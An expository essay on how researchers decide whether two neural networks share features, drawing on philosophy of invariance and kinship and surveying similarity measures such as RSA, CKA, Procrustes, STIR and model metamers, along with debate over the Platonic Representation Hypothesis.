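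Coliva argues that this method lies behind Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, which he explained using the word "game". Tennis has winners and losers but needs more than one player. Solitaire also has winning and losing, but people play it alone. A child can play with dolls alone too, but nobody wins. Tennis and playing with dolls share neither feature, but solitaire connects them by sharing one with each. Coliva stresses that such connecting cases are all that makes these activities a family. The members don't need a common core or a resemblance to a typical game.

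Kinship might mean either of two different structures. A transformation group sorts things into equivalence classes, whereas resemblance produces chains, in which A matches B and B matches C but A need not match C. Methods that match features by a similarity score produce chains. Suppose two features match if their values have a correlation of at least 0.9. If A and B correlate at exactly 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. With three networks, the first may therefore share a feature with the second, and the second may share it with the third, even though the first doesn't share it with the third.

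Counting everything that a chain can reach as one family would restore the equivalence classes, but the chains may never stop. Coliva points out that wars have winners and that people write diaries alone, so each shares a feature with some game. She replies that in practice our needs and purposes keep us from extending the word "game" that far. This is plausible for everyday words, where speakers correct each other, but it helps less with matching features by computer, which requires a stopping rule beforehand.

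Goethe did not think of kinship only as a chain of resemblances. As Coliva notes, he wanted to find the laws by which one organ turns into another, so that he could predict plants nobody had seen. If such laws exist, the leaf and the stamen have in common the rule that generates the series. This is very close to Cassirer's view of concepts. We can't tell from resemblance between neighbours alone whether there is such a rule.

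### Descent and convergence

Goethe made no claim about ancestry in his series of forms. Later biologists explained many such likenesses by common descent, and they distinguish these from convergence, in which likenesses arise independently, as in the wings of birds and insects. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, gives examples from the brain. The optic tectum of a zebrafish and the superior colliculus of a human are homologous, meaning they descend from the same ancestral structure, and their circuits are similar. The mushroom body of a fly and the human pallium both serve learning and memory, but they may have evolved separately, and their circuits differ greatly.

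The article applies these terms to network designs. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 count as homologous because they follow the same plan. Convolutional networks and vision transformers count as convergent because they have very different designs and different features in the early layers, but similar representations in later layers. The article presents this only as an analogy, since networks don't inherit anything through evolution.

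A fine-tuned network has a literal ancestor. Developers copy an existing network and train the copy further, so it starts with all the original's features. A feature found in both networks may therefore simply be left over from the original. Two networks trained from different random seeds have no such common ancestor, even if they have the same design and training data. A feature found in both is thus better evidence that the task, the data or the design favours it, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the universality hypothesis.

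We can't distinguish the two cases by constancy under variation, because features with different origins can have the same invariances. Descent also doesn't guarantee the same invariances. For example, fine-tuning might change what a unit responds to while leaving it in the same place with mostly the same connections. We could then call it the same unit in both networks, in the way that an arm and a wing are the same limb, but it would no longer compute the same feature.

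### What shared invariances determine

Two different properties can be invariant under the same group. Corfield's notes on Cassirer, *invariance*, use the area of a triangle as an example of an invariant, since it stays the same when we move, turn or reflect the triangle. The perimeter also stays the same. But a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6 and one with sides 5, 5 and 8 both have an area of 12, while their perimeters are 16 and 18.

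This is because area and perimeter are each unchanged by much more than these rigid motions. If we slide the top corner of a triangle parallel to the base, the area stays the same and the perimeter changes. If we slide it along an ellipse whose foci are the ends of the base, the perimeter stays the same and the area changes. To tell properties apart by their invariances, we would have to consider every reversible change that leaves each of them unchanged, including changes nobody would think of trying.

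If we knew every reversible change that leaves a feature unchanged, we would know its level sets exactly. Suppose that exactly the same reversible changes leave features f and h unchanged, and that f(x) = f(y) for two inputs x and y. Swapping x and y while keeping every other input fixed leaves f unchanged, so it must also leave h unchanged, which means that h(x) = h(y). The same argument works with f and h exchanged, so features with the same complete set of invariances have the same level sets. The converse also holds, because a reversible change leaves a feature unchanged exactly when it keeps every input in the same level set.

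How much do the level sets tell us about the feature? Suppose that f and h have the same ones, so that f(x) = f(y) exactly when h(x) = h(y). For each value v that f takes, choose an input x with f(x) = v, and define

r(v) = h(x)

It makes no difference which x we choose, because h has the same value at all of them. So for every input,

h(x) = r(f(x))

The function r is also one-to-one. If r(v) = r(w), choose x with f(x) = v and y with f(y) = w. Then h(x) = h(y), so f(x) = f(y), and v = w. Thus h is f with its values relabelled. Any one-to-one relabelling preserves the level sets, so the level sets determine f only up to such a relabelling.

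Matching features by what leaves them unchanged does not even determine their sign. The features x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have the same level sets, but the first goes up when the left pixel gets brighter and the second goes down. A monitor built to raise an alarm at high values of one would raise it in the wrong cases if connected to the other. Max Newman raised a larger version of this problem for structural descriptions of the world, and W. V. Quine raised one for translation.

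With images, only the sign and spacing of the values remain undetermined. Suppose that brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and that both features vary continuously with it. Then the relabelling r is also continuous, and a continuous function on an interval that never repeats a value must either always increase or always decrease. One pair of inputs with different values is enough to determine the sign. Text offers no such guarantee, because no continuous path leads from one sentence to another, so a relabelling could turn the values 1, 2 and 3 into 7, −4 and 50.

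On a finite collection of texts, a feature's activation rarely takes exactly the same value twice, except for zero. If neither of two features repeats a value, every level set contains just one text, so the features have the same level sets no matter what they respond to. Any useful test therefore has to count nearly equal values as equal.

### Approximate constancy

Cassirer knew that perception does not achieve exact invariance. He wrote that all perception is confined to "more or less", a phrase he took from Plato, and that finding the limits was a task for psychologists. James Cutting, a psychologist who studied vision, thought this concession considerably weakened the parallel with geometry. In *Four Assumptions About Invariance in Perception* (1983), he argues that perceptual invariants have thresholds, some of which may be so high that perceivers can't use the invariant at all.

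One of his examples is the pattern of movement we see when we walk towards a wall. Everything in view streams outwards from a single point, which marks where we are heading. Mathematically, this point is an excellent guide, but in experiments where people approached a surface head-on, they could locate it only to within about ten degrees. The invariant is in the light that reaches the eye, but people make poor use of it. We should likewise expect that a property of the inputs may be constant under some change without any network encoding it.

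Thresholds also weaken the equivalence classes that groups provide, because if we count two values as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance, small differences can add up. The classes then become chains again, in which adjacent members match but the two ends may not. The two accounts of kinship therefore differ less in practice than in theory. An approximate invariance test shows resemblance, and whoever uses it has to decide how long a chain to accept.

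Some changes, such as blurring or cropping a photograph, destroy information and can't be undone, so they don't belong to any group. We can still ask whether a feature keeps its value when we blur the image, but the images we can reach from one another are no longer guaranteed to form separate classes.

### Who chooses the transformations?

Cutting's other main objection was that talk of groups and invariants can be empty. Everything is invariant under the transformation that does nothing. The mathematician E. T. Bell had complained that Klein's success led people to announce that some collection formed a group as if this were an advance. His example was the whole numbers under addition, and he thought the sensible response was "What of it?" Cutting believed that the concepts would help psychologists only if psychologists could say which invariants perceivers use and which transformations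 matter.

Klein could leave the choice of group open because any group gives a legitimate geometry. Cassirer's answer for perception was that each transformation follows a rule that we can state in general terms. In a passage that Corfield quotes, Cassirer borrows a phrase from the psychologist Max Wertheimer and says that perception must be capable of "grasping intrinsic necessities". Changes in viewpoint and changes of musical key both follow such rules.

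This answer rules out many changes, including the swap of two arbitrary inputs that the proof about level sets relied on. The invariances determine the level sets when we allow every reversible change, but no perceiver or network will ever meet most of those changes. Allowing only changes that follow a rule makes the test more meaningful, although features with different level sets may then pass it together, as area and perimeter do under rigid motions.

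The answer also leaves open which rules to use, since enlarging and stretching follow rules just as turning does. According to Peláez, Cassirer held that, for perception, only observation can show which constancies exist and how far each extends. Later experiments suggest that these constancies vary even for one observer. Roger Shepard, whom Corfield also quotes, studied what people see when two views of an object alternate on a screen. Given enough time between the views, people see one rigid object moving. When the views alternate faster, they still see a single object, but it seems to bend or change shape.

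A perceiver's needs also matter. In Shepard's example, a wool slipper is something warm to wear for a person, something to chew for a teething puppy and food for a moth larva. Its shape is equally constant for all three, but only the person has much use for that constancy. The task limits an artificial network in a similar way. A network that reads handwritten digits can't be invariant under half-turns, because it couldn't tell a 6 from a 9, but a network that counts coins in a photograph can be.

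## What do representational similarity measures count as the same?

Researchers also face the choice of transformations when they compare whole layers. A representational similarity measure scores how alike two representations of the same inputs are. Every such measure gives a perfect score to some pairs that aren't identical, so choosing a measure also means choosing a group of transformations to ignore. An early measure came out of a philosophical dispute about meaning.

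### Can we compare two activation spaces?

Paul Churchland argued that a network's activation space, which has one axis for each unit, is also a space of meanings. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes the early version of his theory, in which each axis stands for some property that matters to the task, and an activation vector's position along the axes determines its meaning. In a space for colours, for example, each axis might stand for a range of wavelengths.

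Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing concepts by their positions works only within a single space. Before we can say that your concept and mine have similar positions, we need to know that your axes mean the same as mine, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. A network with three units and a network with ten don't even have the same number of axes.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare distances instead of positions. Their method gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs within each network, and correlates the two lists. The networks can have different numbers of units. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a network's whole activation space doesn't change its distances. Enlarging the space multiplies every distance by the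 same factor, which doesn't change the correlation.

They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of each sample at different wavelengths. The networks received the samples in one of four codes, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the senses of different species:

- The "real" code consisted of 12 decimal numbers.
- The binary code wrote the same 12 numbers as 96 zeros and ones.
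- The Gaussian code spread each of the 12 numbers over five units.
- The sequential code gave only the sample's place in the list, which happened to be sorted by colour.

For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units, each from a different seed. The correlations between networks with the same code were all above 0.87, and those between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units, all trained on the real code, had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other but only 0.23 with the inputs, so they had not simply copied the arrangement of the inputs.

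The evidence about different "species" is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Before any training, distances in the real and Gaussian codes already had a correlation of nearly 1, and distances in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code was very different. In the second experiment, networks trained on it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the real code, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Townsend repeated the experiments from a longer version of the paper, published in 2000, and got similar results. But when he trained networks to recognise faces, the arrangement of the different people varied between networks.

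Churchland called the method a "decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought it answered a different question. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties, such as how animate something is. Even a perfect method for finding similar brain states in brains of different sizes would not show that those states have similar meanings. They compared the problem the method addresses to asking how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers.

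In one of their examples, my concepts have positions on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours have the same three plus animacy, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. We place rocks identically on the dimensions we share, but our concepts of a rock are hardly alike. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can sit inside a larger one. It is less of a problem for correlating distances, because the extra dimension changes the distances between inputs that differ in animacy.

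Fodor and Lepore were right that we can't tell what activations are about from the distances between them. Laakso and Cottrell could compare their networks only because they knew which colour sample had caused each activation vector. Their method matches activations by their shared inputs, then tests whether the networks arrange those inputs in the same way. Knowing that they do is useful, but it isn't enough to show that their activations mean the same thing.

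### Four ways to score a layer

Neuroscientists faced a similar obstacle. *Representational similarity analysis*, a 2008 paper whose title became the name of a method, points out that testing a computer model against brain recordings normally requires deciding which units of the model correspond to which recording channels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this in much the same way as Laakso and Cottrell did. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, set out three steps:

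1. Record the activation vector for each input in each system.
2. For each system, make a table of how dissimilar the vectors are for every pair of inputs. A popular choice is one minus the correlation between the two vectors, and another is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance.
3. Correlate the two tables. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the entries instead of their values, in case the two systems' dissimilarities don't have a straight-line relationship.

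To test whether the correlation between two tables of distances could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the input labels in one table many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high. Each table shows which inputs a layer represents differently. If the Euclidean distance for two inputs is zero, the layer gives them the same activation vector, so they are in the same level set of every feature that could be read from that layer.

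The other three measures work on the activations directly. Let X and Y be the tables of activations for two networks, with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted from its entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units with the highest possible correlation over the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The score is usually the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

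Orthogonal Procrustes uses the kind of fit that Truong and Phan applied to their digit classifiers. The measure is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q:

min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Zero means a perfect match.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes it as the de facto standard in machine learning. Its formula is

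CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX measures how much one of Y's units varies with one of X's, so the numerator adds up the squared covariation of all such pairs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which are tables of similarities between inputs. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA.

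### Choosing a measure means choosing a group

Suppose a two-unit layer gives four inputs the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a second network's activations are the same four points rotated by any angle, all four measures indicate a perfect match, provided that RSA uses Euclidean distances.

Now suppose instead that the second network has the same points with the first axis stretched threefold: (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For CKA, the products of the tables are

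YᵀX = (6, 0; 0, 2),  XᵀX = (2, 0; 0, 2),  YᵀY = (18, 0; 0, 2)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The score is (36 + 4) / (√8 × √328), or about 0.78. CCA stays at 1, because weights can undo the stretch. RSA compares the distances between the points. In the first network, the two opposite pairs are 2 apart and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. After the stretch, the opposite pairs are 6 and 2 apart and the others 3.16. The correlation between these lists is 0.32, and the correlation between their ranks is exactly 0.

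| Measure | Unchanged by rotation? | By scaling all units equally? | By any invertible linear map? | Result after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.78 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.32, or 0 with ranks |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Yes | No | No | Distance of 2.83 |

All four measures also ignore the order of the units and any constant added to a unit. The same pair of layers can count as a perfect match or as completely unrelated, depending on the measure. Small changes to a measure can change which transformations it ignores. For example, RSA that compares vectors by their correlation is generally affected by rotation, because rotating a vector changes the average of its entries.

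Klabunde and colleagues write that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations that make two representations equivalent. These transformations differ from case to case. They mention word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", so a rotation would destroy the meaning of the axes.

None of the four groups quite fits a ReLU layer. Rescaling a single unit in such a layer makes no real difference, but it can lower CKA, as it did in the example. CKA also ignores rotation, which ReLU doesn't permit. Godfrey and colleagues designed a version of Procrustes around the changes that ReLU does permit. CKA and ordinary Procrustes are more suitable for a transformer's residual stream, where rotation is permitted.

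Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights could undo one. One of their two reasons was that training is sensitive to such maps. For example, gradient descent in a linear network learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what the network learns first, but rotating them does not.

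Their other reason is that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish wide layers. If a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, and no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, an invertible linear map can turn its vectors into those of any other such layer. With 500 test images and layers of 512 units, CCA would usually give the same score whatever the networks had learned.

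One test of the measures used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, trained from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, each measure was used to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one in the same position. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for predicting one layer from another by linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of CCA. But on transformers, whose layers are all equally wide, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was slightly better than linear CKA.

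Procrustes has an advantage that the layer-matching test doesn't measure. It is a true distance, so if A is within 1 of B and B is within 1 of C, then A is within 2 of C. Klabunde and colleagues list CKA as lacking this property. A chain of approximate Procrustes matches can still drift, but by no more than the sum of the distances between successive matches.

### How a high score can mislead

CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting it as a version of CCA in which each pair of directions counts in proportion to the variance along both. Suppose that two layers each encode eleven uncorrelated features. They share one, which has ten times the variance of each of the others, and the remaining ten in each layer have nothing to do with those in the other. The shared feature accounts for only half of each layer's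 variance, but

CKA = (10 × 10) / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 0.91

The average squared canonical correlation is 1/11, or about 0.09. Neither measure is wrong. CCA gives a direction that hardly varies the same weight as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. The low-variance direction may be noise, but it may also be a rare feature that matters a great deal when it is active.

Kornblith and colleagues compared two of their trained image classifiers and found that they shared mainly the directions with the most variance. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

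The choice of inputs can also produce false matches, as with Olah and colleagues' detectors of fur and dogs. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle is on a road. If one network registers only whether a photograph shows an animal, and another registers only the colour of the ground, RSA and CKA give perfect scores because both networks sort the photographs into the same two groups. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain why studies using RSA disagree about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

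Even without such a coincidence, two networks may agree because both preserve similarities already present in the inputs. This is why it matters that Laakso and Cottrell's hidden layers had low correlations with the input codes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) mentions a 2022 method by Cui and colleagues that uses regression to remove this effect from RSA and CKA.

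All these scores depend on the inputs tested, so CKA can also be high for two networks that ignore different changes to their inputs. A high score also doesn't establish that one network could use the other's activations. Researchers test that by stitching the networks together.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim based on such scores is that networks in general are becoming more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a network that models either one well enough should end up representing the event.

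One argument for the hypothesis is that the more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. The hypothesis resembles the universality hypothesis but extends it to networks trained on different kinds of data. It also concerns how networks arrange inputs, whereas universality in *Zoom In* concerned individual features and circuits.

To test it, Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculated the fraction of inputs the two lists shared. This measure ignores more than CKA does, since any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours the same leaves the score unchanged. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the first an image from Wikipedia and the second its caption.

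Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, but the agreement was low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, using ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images. This means that the two models shared 1.35 of the ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 of a neighbour expected by chance.

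*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) offers some theoretical support. It describes a mathematical model in which a "perfect" version of the hypothesis holds for a deep linear network embedded in a larger network. The paper also shows that most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss are not Platonic. At least in this model, then, low loss is not enough to explain convergence, and the training process must favour the Platonic solutions.

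#### Does the agreement survive a baseline?

Gröger and colleagues found two ways in which larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. The first is through wider layers. If two layers of 1,024 units contain only independent random noise and are compared on 1,024 inputs, linear CKA is about 0.5 instead of 0, because a few chance correlations are inevitable among so many pairs of units and squaring them keeps them from cancelling out. Larger models can also score higher because they have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs that could score high by chance.

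Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that the two models' activations no longer correspond to the same inputs, and recomputing the score many times. They set the original score to zero if shuffled data could easily produce it. If the original score was the maximum over all pairs of layers, they take the maximum for the shuffled data too. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA. Vision and language models still agreed significantly on which inputs were neighbours, though not on the distances between them. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

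Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this holds for an input's closest neighbours. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 inputs, and in one that small, even the nearest neighbour may not be very similar to the input. The researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million inputs. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in equally large collections. When the researchers instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models was stable as the collection grew.

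The researchers also tried 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, with detailed captions written by a language model. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high by RSA. Three directions carried 80% of CKA's weight. When the researchers kept only those three, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The other directions contained more than noise, because language models agreed closely with one another about the finer arrangement within each category, as did vision models. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words.

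The claimed trend has also weakened. As recent language models improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge, they did not become more similar to the family of vision models that Koepke and colleagues used. The trend partly continued on the older tests of language prediction and common sense.

#### What are the networks converging on?

Two papers from November 2026 show how much similarity scores still depend on the measurement procedure. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption is a noisy description of a scene, so a model that reacts strongly to the wording gets a lower score. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed with vision models more than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After a correction for this noise, the encoder fell behind the Pythia language models on a collection of captioned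 videos. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) argues that reporting only the best pair of layers hides which layers and dimensions agree.

Researchers also disagree about what the shared representation would be, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. The paper adds that the agreement between models can't be due to the models alone, because a representation also depends on the data used to test it.

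*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem close to Fodor and Lepore's. Suppose something in a network responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night. Does it represent horses, and sometimes make mistakes, or does it represent "horse or cow in the dark"? Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the paper argues that measures based on covariance can't solve it. Even if two networks respond alike to every input we test, we may not know what either represents, let alone whether what they represent is reality.

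The evidence so far supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Vision and language models group things into similar broad categories, as expected, since people took the photographs and wrote the text. The evidence for finer convergence is much stronger for models trained on the same kind of data.

### No individual matches

All of these measures give one number for a whole layer. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a table of distances as abstracting from the roles of individual neurons, which makes it possible to compare a brain with a computer model. But it also means we can't tell from the score which feature in one network corresponds to which in the other.

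In the four-point example, the first unit responds to the inputs with 1, −1, 0 and 0, so it distinguishes the first two and treats the last two alike. If we rotate the points by 45 degrees, both units respond to all four inputs with 0.71 or −0.71. CKA is still 1, but neither unit responds as the first one did before. The old feature is now a direction, given by the sum of the two new units divided by √2. To find it we need the rotation, which Procrustes computes as an intermediate step and CKA does not.

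When the match is imperfect, we can't even determine from the score whether a particular feature has a counterpart. In the example with eleven features, CKA was 0.91 although the layers shared only one. A researcher who had found one of the other ten in the first network would not find it in the second.

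## Do two networks ignore the same changes to their inputs?

To compare what two networks ignore, researchers have to change the inputs and check which changes each network responds to. Computing CKA on a fixed set of inputs can't show which changes a network ignores.

Suppose one network has the single feature f = x₁ − x₂ and another has h = x₁. In the test images, the right pixel is always 0.2, so h always exceeds f by 0.2 and CKA is 1. Now replace each test image with a new one that has the same value of f:

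| Original image | New image | f, before and after | h before | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The first network can't distinguish any new image from the one it replaced, but the second can distinguish all of them. CKA between the old and new values of h is only 0.25.

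### How STIR works

This procedure is the basis of STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), which Nanda, Speicher and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the activations that input x produces in a chosen layer of networks 1 and 2, respectively.

1. Choose a set X of ordinary inputs, such as 1,000 photographs.
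2. For each photograph x, start with an image x′ made of random pixels. Keep the weights of network 1 fixed and adjust the pixels of x′ in small steps, each of which reduces ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖. This is gradient descent, the method that usually trains weights, applied to the image instead.
3. Continue until x and x′ are identically represented inputs for network 1, which in practice means that, for some small tolerance δ,

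   ‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ / ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ

4. Give network 2 both the photographs X and the new images X′, and compute CKA between the two sets of activations.

The score is the average over k repetitions:

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = (1/k) Σ CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′))

CKA here compares network 2 with itself. Network 1 only supplies the new images, so exchanging the networks can change the score. Nanda and colleagues give the extreme case of a network with the same activations for every input. It ignores every change and so shares all the invariances of any other network, while a network that responds to anything at all can't share all of its invariances. (The score itself is undefined for a constant network, because the CKA formula becomes zero divided by zero.)

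If network 2 shared every invariance of network 1 exactly, then m₁(x′) = m₁(x) would always imply m₂(x′) = m₂(x). By the same argument as for level sets, there would be a function r with

m₂(x) = r(m₁(x))

for every input, so anyone who knew network 1's activations could in principle work out network 2's. If the sharing went both ways, r would be one-to-one. It might still be far too complicated for a later layer to use, which is a matter for stitching, where Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also make use of identically represented inputs.

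STIR scores can be too high because CKA ignores any constant added to a unit. If we brighten both pixels of every test image by 0.1, f stays the same and h rises by 0.1. The score is then 1, even though the second network responded to every change. Something similar could happen with real networks if the synthetic images share a texture that shifts all the activations in the same way.

### Two seeds of the same network

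Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and compared their last hidden layers. They trained some networks in the ordinary way and others adversarially. Adversarial training repeatedly looks for small changes to the training images that mislead the network, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly.

| Networks | CKA | STIR in each direction | STIR with images chosen to separate them | Same predicted class for the new images |
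|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 | 52% and 35% |
| Two adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 | 89% and 90% |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 | 14% and 56% |

The two ordinary networks are the most similar by CKA. But when one of them has almost the same activations for a photograph and a synthetic image, the other often doesn't, and the two frequently assign the synthetic image to different classes. The adversarially trained networks have a slightly lower CKA but share far more of their invariances.

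In the last row, the first STIR score uses images from the ordinary network to test the adversarially trained one, and the second does the reverse. The second score is higher, so the ordinary network shares more of the adversarially trained network's invariances than vice versa. Nanda and colleagues suggest that adversarial training prevents some bad invariances that ordinary training allows.

For the scores below 0.1, the search looked for images that network 1 represents alike and network 2 represents as differently as possible, by minimising

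‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

If the search required an exact match in network 1, it would find no difference between two networks with the same invariances. But the formula favors a slightly worse match in network 1 if the difference in network 2 grows by more. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, but they do show that a STIR of 0.93 does not guarantee shared invariances for every image. Nanda and colleagues considered this version too pessimistic for comparing networks and used the ordinary one for the rest of their experiments.

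In ordinary networks, early layers shared more invariances than late ones, while in adversarially trained networks all layers shared about equally many. The exact training method also mattered. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks by three methods that made them about equally resistant to misleading changes, but networks trained by different methods often scored only about 0.5 when compared. The scores were much higher for VGG16, another network design.

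### Robustness, fine-tuning and what survives

*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) reports a similar result for networks of different designs. On synthetic images that keep only the features a network uses, the networks were much less alike than the usual measures indicate. They became more alike as they became more robust, meaning more resistant to misleading changes. The paper concludes that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

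Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this with four similarity measures and three collections of photographs. Their search for an image that imitates a given picture starts from a photograph of something else instead of random pixels. This separates features that normally occur together, like a dog's fur and ears. When the search imitated a picture of a fish for two robust networks, it added fins and a fishy texture to the starting photograph but not the dark background of the original.

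On these synthetic images, more robust networks were more alike in all three collections. On ordinary photographs, the trend was clear only for ImageNet, the largest collection. In the other two collections, three of the four measures showed no significant trend. Even on ImageNet, more robust networks agreed less often about what a photograph showed.

Klabunde and colleagues traced this disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into a class. When they trained new final layers on top of the unchanged networks, the predictions agreed more often. So two networks can ignore mostly the same changes and still draw the boundaries between classes in different places. A feature's invariances therefore don't determine how the rest of the network uses it.

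STIR can also reveal what a fine-tuned network keeps from its ancestor. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, define forgetting and learning for a layer as

forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned | original),  learning = 1 − STIR(original | fine-tuned)

After a 12-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to classify CIFAR-10, CKA indicated that its early layers had hardly changed. But the first layers had forgotten old invariances and learned new ones about as much as the last layers had, and some invariances had moved from deeper layers to shallower ones. A layer can therefore keep its arrangement of images while changing what it ignores, and comparing layers in the same position may miss an invariance that has moved.

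### Metamers

Vision scientists have long studied metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks with the same kind of search as STIR. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than chance on three measures and the network put both in the same class.

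People then sorted the metamers of ten image classifiers into 16 categories. They recognised those from early layers, which closely resembled the originals, but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, which often looked like noise. The result was the same for speech-recognition networks, whose metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

This pattern over the layers arises because each layer can add invariances but can't remove any, so networks have more ways to differ towards the end. If information only flows forward, two inputs with the same activations at one layer also have the same activations at every later layer.

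Other networks also often failed to recognise the late metamers, and people and other networks largely recognised the same ones. Feather and colleagues concluded that many of a network's invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning that neither people nor other networks share them. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both to recognise, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncratic invariances. If it had only replaced them with new ones, the metamers should have been no easier for other networks to recognise.

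However, robustness doesn't fully explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but the one that distorted the image less when reducing its resolution between layers had much more recognisable metamers.

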